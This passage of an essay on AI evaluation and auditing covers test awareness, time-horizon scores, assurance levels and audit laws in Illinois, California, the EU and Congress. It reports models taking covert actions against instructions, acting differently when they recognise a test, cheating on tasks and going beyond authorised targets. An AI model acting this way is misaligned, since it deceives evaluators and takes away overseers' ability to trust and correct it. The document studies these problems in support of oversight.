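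An experiment on o3, an older OpenAI model, gives better evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how researchers edited the model's written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate at which it took covert actions against its instructions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the difference can't arise merely because the model happened to be more suspicious on easy tasks. But the experiment covered only one model, and later models may react differently.

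A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview with probes, which are small programs trained to detect a pattern in a model's internal activity. It found signs of unstated awareness 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time. Anthropic also used a tool that translates internal activity into text, and found such signs in 16% of the cases where the model had not mentioned a test.

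Apollo argues from this that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals. It adds that safety training may teach a model to stop expressing a bad aim without removing the aim itself. Apollo also wants evaluators to be able to turn down the internal signal associated with tests, so that the model acts as though the situation were real. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

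These experiments show that internal access can reveal suspicions that don't appear in the chain of thought, and that suppressing them can change a model's behaviour. They don't show that a model has no suspicions when the probes find none, because there is no independent record to check the probes against. The 6.5% and 16% figures come from different methods, so comparing them can't show whether awareness is increasing. Suppressing one signal may also disturb others, so some of the extra misbehaviour could come from the intervention itself.

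Apollo says internal signals are harder to suppress through training than words are. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurement of it, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. METR reached a similar conclusion, starting from Sol's open cheating. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour.

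### A score for another version

Even a good test measures only the model version tested. METR's chart lists its Mythos Preview result, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, under the label "(early)". A later checkpoint might score higher, as one did in AISI's attack simulation.

A tested model can differ from the released one in its safeguards as well as its checkpoint. When it launched Astra, OpenAI reported a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra never did. Sol's figure helps in judging what the model tends to do if its safeguards fail, but a customer can't infer from it how often the finished product would do the same. OpenAI's sentence also gives the setup only for Sol, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra was tested under the same conditions.

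A newer version isn't always better at everything, either. By early December OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi, in *AI #197*, found more intelligent but less useful in many ways. That is only one user's impression, but it is a reason not to assume that every later Astra will at least match the September scores.

### How much better reporting can fix

Defenders of testing can reply that every measurement depends on its conditions, and that scores are usable if testers follow a standard protocol, try several harnesses and state the limits. This is largely right for harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both kinds of result and explains the difference, so readers can choose the one that fits their question.

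A fixed protocol can also give good comparisons when the individual figures are rough. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. A plausible systematic error in those estimates could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. The analysis couldn't test whether METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would also bias the estimates.

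Even on a fixed scale, equal steps may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

When scoring rules are disputed, testers can publish the result under each rule, as METR did for Sol. This is honest, and it works well when the results are close. OpenAI's guidance cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, whose horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. A reader can plan around a range like that, but not around one from 11 hours to over 270. METR needs more long tasks that are hard to cheat on, and it has changed its tasks openly before. In January METR (2026)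 enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-evaluated models on the new collection so that their scores stayed comparable.

The reply only partly works for elicitation. Stating the budget and methods keeps careful readers from mistaking a low score for the limit of what the model can do, but no protocol can rule out a better method. Naming the exact checkpoint and safeguards would prevent most confusion between versions, and a signed record from secure hardware could show which version ran.

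Better reporting helps least with evaluation awareness. A standard protocol might make it worse, because a model may recognise a familiar test more easily than a new one. Running the test in several harnesses doesn't help if the model recognises it in all of them. An evaluator can report how often the model mentioned being tested, but Anthropic's measurements suggest that this count can be far lower than the number of times the model recognised the test.

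## What does an auditor's statement commit to, and who answers if it is wrong?

An auditor can confirm a score without being able to tell whether the model recognised the test, so she has to word her statement carefully. Accountants faced the same problem with company accounts long ago. Their professional standards describe three kinds of engagement, each requiring a different amount of work and different wording.

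An ordinary audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance. The auditor studies how the company keeps its records and works out where serious errors are most likely. She then tests samples and asks outsiders, such as the company's bank, to confirm what the company has told her. She needs enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and she states her conclusion positively: "in our opinion" the accounts are fair "in all material respects". An error is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. Reasonable assurance is a high standard but not a guarantee, because even a careful auditor can miss a well-hidden fraud.

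Limited assurance takes less work. The accountant mostly questions the company's staff and looks for figures that don't fit together, and she investigates further only if something seems wrong. She reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error. Someone who barely looked could truthfully write the same words, so international standards require the accountant to summarise her work.

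In the third kind of engagement, the accountant and her client agree on a list of procedures, such as comparing 50 invoices with 50 delivery notes. She carries them out and reports what she found, including any mismatches, but gives no opinion. Readers have to decide what the findings mean and whether the procedures were the right ones.

### Four levels for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI companies. Each level combines access, time and the chance of catching a company that lies.

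| Level | Access | Duration | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with its chain of thought; the company's written statements | Usually a few weeks | Takes the company's statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff interviews | Months | Can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
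| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Can catch most concealment, but not a sophisticated attack on the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Designed to catch determined cheating, though a completely new method might succeed |

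In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They very loosely estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels.

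Money is probably not the main obstacle for companies of this size. AAL-3 requires a company to give outsiders access to everything, and someone other than the company must pay them. METR's programme at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-3 so far, but it would fall short if, as Reuters reported, it excludes the architecture of Anthropic's models.

The scale also compresses a lot into one number, so an evaluator with white-box access to one model for two weeks doesn't fit any of the levels. She might know more about that model than an AAL-2 auditor but much less about the company.

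A more serious worry is that the labels could reassure people too much. AAL-2's label, "moderate assurance", sounds like moderate protection against a dishonest company, but AAL-2 assumes the company is honest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. They also warn that an auditor can be right about what she examined and still mislead people about the company. She might find that its main product is well controlled but not examine a riskier internal version. Or the company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool the week after she leaves.

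As a remedy, they propose that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would help anyone who reads the report itself, but it wouldn't stop a company from quoting the label in its advertising a year later.

Still, auditors who use the scale have to say what they could have missed. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor writes that she spent three weeks testing the system through an API and "found no evidence" that attackers could depend on it for new kinds of cyberattack. Accountants call this kind of conclusion limited assurance, and the reader can see from it how short the search was.

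### Three statements about 30 tasks

Suppose an auditor examines the company whose unreleased model solved 30 of 100 hazardous tasks, against the company's own limit of 50. She could sign any of these statements, from weakest to strongest:

1. "We counted the answers marked as solved in the results file the company gave us. There were 30 out of 100. We give no opinion on the file or the test."
2. "We read the test plan and the logs, questioned the testing staff, and regraded ten of the 70 failures, chosen at random. Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the model scored 50 or more."
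3. "In our opinion, the checkpoint identified below, with its safeguards off, solved 30 of the 100 tasks under rules fixed before the test, and no other run of this test on this checkpoint reached 50."

| Statement | Evidence she needs | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreed procedure | The file and her count | She miscounted, or used a different file |
| 2. Limited assurance | The plan, the logs, notes of the interviews, ten regraded answers | She skipped some of the work, or saw signs of a score of 50 or more and left them out |
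| 3. Reasonable assurance | All 100 answers regraded; rules the company committed to in advance; proof of which checkpoint ran and that its safeguards were off; job records that the testing team doesn't control | The count, checkpoint, safeguards or date of the rules was wrong, or another run reached 50 |

The ten regraded answers in the second statement are better evidence than they may seem. To turn a score of 50 into 30, somebody would have to mark at least 20 correct answers as failures. If 20 of the 70 recorded failures were really correct answers, the chance that ten random picks would miss all of them is

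(50/70) × (49/69) × … × (41/61) ≈ 0.026

or about 3%. The auditor can manage with so few because she is looking only for an error large enough to matter. A true score of 33 would make no difference to a limit of 50. It might matter to a reader who wants to know whether the model has improved on its predecessor's 32, so the statement has to say which question it answers.

Suppose the company ran the test twice and hid a run that scored 55. The third statement is then false, but the first two are still true, because the auditor did what she said she did and saw no sign of the hidden run. If the logs contained an obvious trace of that run and she overlooked it, the second statement would still be true, but she would have done the work badly.

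The third statement is hard to support today. To rule out a hidden run, the auditor needs a full account of how the company used its computers, which Brundage and colleagues associate mainly with the higher levels. More realistically, she could state that she found no other run in the job records she examined, and name those records. Either version would remain true even if better elicitation later got the same model to solve 50 tasks.

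### Suing the auditor

An auditor has more reason to be careful if she will face consequences for a mistake. But courts have often been reluctant to let people who didn't hire an auditor sue her for carelessness. In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified accounts showing that the rubber importer Fred Stern & Co. was worth more than $1 million, when it was insolvent. The lender Ultramares relied on the accounts and lost its money when Stern collapsed. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled that Ultramares could not recover its loss by showing that the accountants had been negligent. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

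The court did leave room for a claim of fraud, partly because the accountants had certified as a fact that the balance sheet agreed with the company's books. Cardozo wrote that if someone states a thing as true to their own knowledge and it is false, believing it is no excuse. An AI auditor who writes "there were 30" therefore takes a different risk from one who writes "in our opinion".

The law has since become less strict in places. Some American states let people sue if the accountant knew they would rely on the report, and federal law lets investors sue over accounts that an accountant certified for a share offering. Suppose an AI auditor knew that an insurer would receive her report. If courts treated her like an accountant, the insurer would have a much better case than a hospital that found the report online.

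Heavier liability might not produce better statements. If someone used a model to carry out a major attack, the losses could far exceed what an organisation with 50 employees could pay. An auditor who feared being held liable for them would sign only the first of the three statements, or refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. That seems sensible if the protection doesn't cover an auditor who claims to have done work she skipped.

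Licensing gives the public another remedy, because a regulator can revoke a licence without anyone having to prove a loss. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with that power, modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. Mistakes can also damage an auditor's reputation without any action by a court or regulator, as long as they come to light. The third statement puts the auditor's reputation at much greater risk than the second, because a single leaked log could disprove it. Readers therefore have a reason to take the third statement more seriously.

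### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require audits of frontier AI companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026; *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as July 6. The law applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits don't begin until January 2028.

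According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflict-of-interest checks and publication of the report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. METR has had to negotiate for such access.

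According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the auditor checks whether a company complied with its own published safety framework. This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If the framework sets a limit of 50 solved tasks, she can report that the company ignored it. But a model that solved 85 would comply if the company had chosen a limit of 90.

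Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so a hospital that relied on a bad audit could not sue under it. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Registered auditors in California

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a company to hire an auditor, but one of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register by January 2029, after which nobody may carry out a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a voluntary check of one test score might fall outside the rules.

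A registered auditor can't have a financial or business relationship with the company that would reasonably be expected to impair her independence, though she can charge it a reasonable fee. A joint business group like Anthropic's with Accenture might well be such a relationship. She also can't audit her own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. She must keep her evidence for ten years, so an investigator could examine it if the model later caused harm. If she breaks the rules, the state can remove her from the register and refer her to the Attorney General.

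The auditor must include in her report a signed statement that she conducted the audit as the law requires. This commits her to a procedure but not to a particular level of assurance. Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards, which allow all three kinds of engagement. Two auditors could therefore both comply with AB 1405 after doing very different amounts of work.

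A more useful requirement is that she describe any material gaps in her evidence or access. METR has generally disclosed such gaps anyway, but a less scrupulous auditor might not. The main weakness is that the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The second law, SB 813, creates a more selective status, the "independent verification organization". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write the criteria by January 2028 and develop a procedure for suspending organisations that fall short. Verification organisations may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on what they find. If somebody sues an AI company for harm, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A good audit can therefore help the company's defence but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

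### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined that summer. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could be important because there are so few suitable evaluators.

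The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks outsiders to test the model themselves, so they produce a new result instead of vouching for the company's. If a company breaks the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start imposing these fines for general-purpose models. The company pays the fine even if the evaluator made the mistake.

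The White House accord of September 2026 has no penalties. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page on which six companies voluntarily agreed to four layers of controls and audits. In the third layer, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, and the accord doesn't promise to make the report public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

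### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require more of auditors than any of these. The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work didn't hold up in practice, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigned for the idea. Verifiers would judge whether a company had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, so unlike the Illinois auditor, they could fail a company that had fully followed a weak framework. They would also have to defend a judgement on which experts disagree. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audits.

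The original bill would also have barred states from imposing new obligations on third-party audits, which could have put the Illinois requirement in doubt. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of that month. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session opens in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
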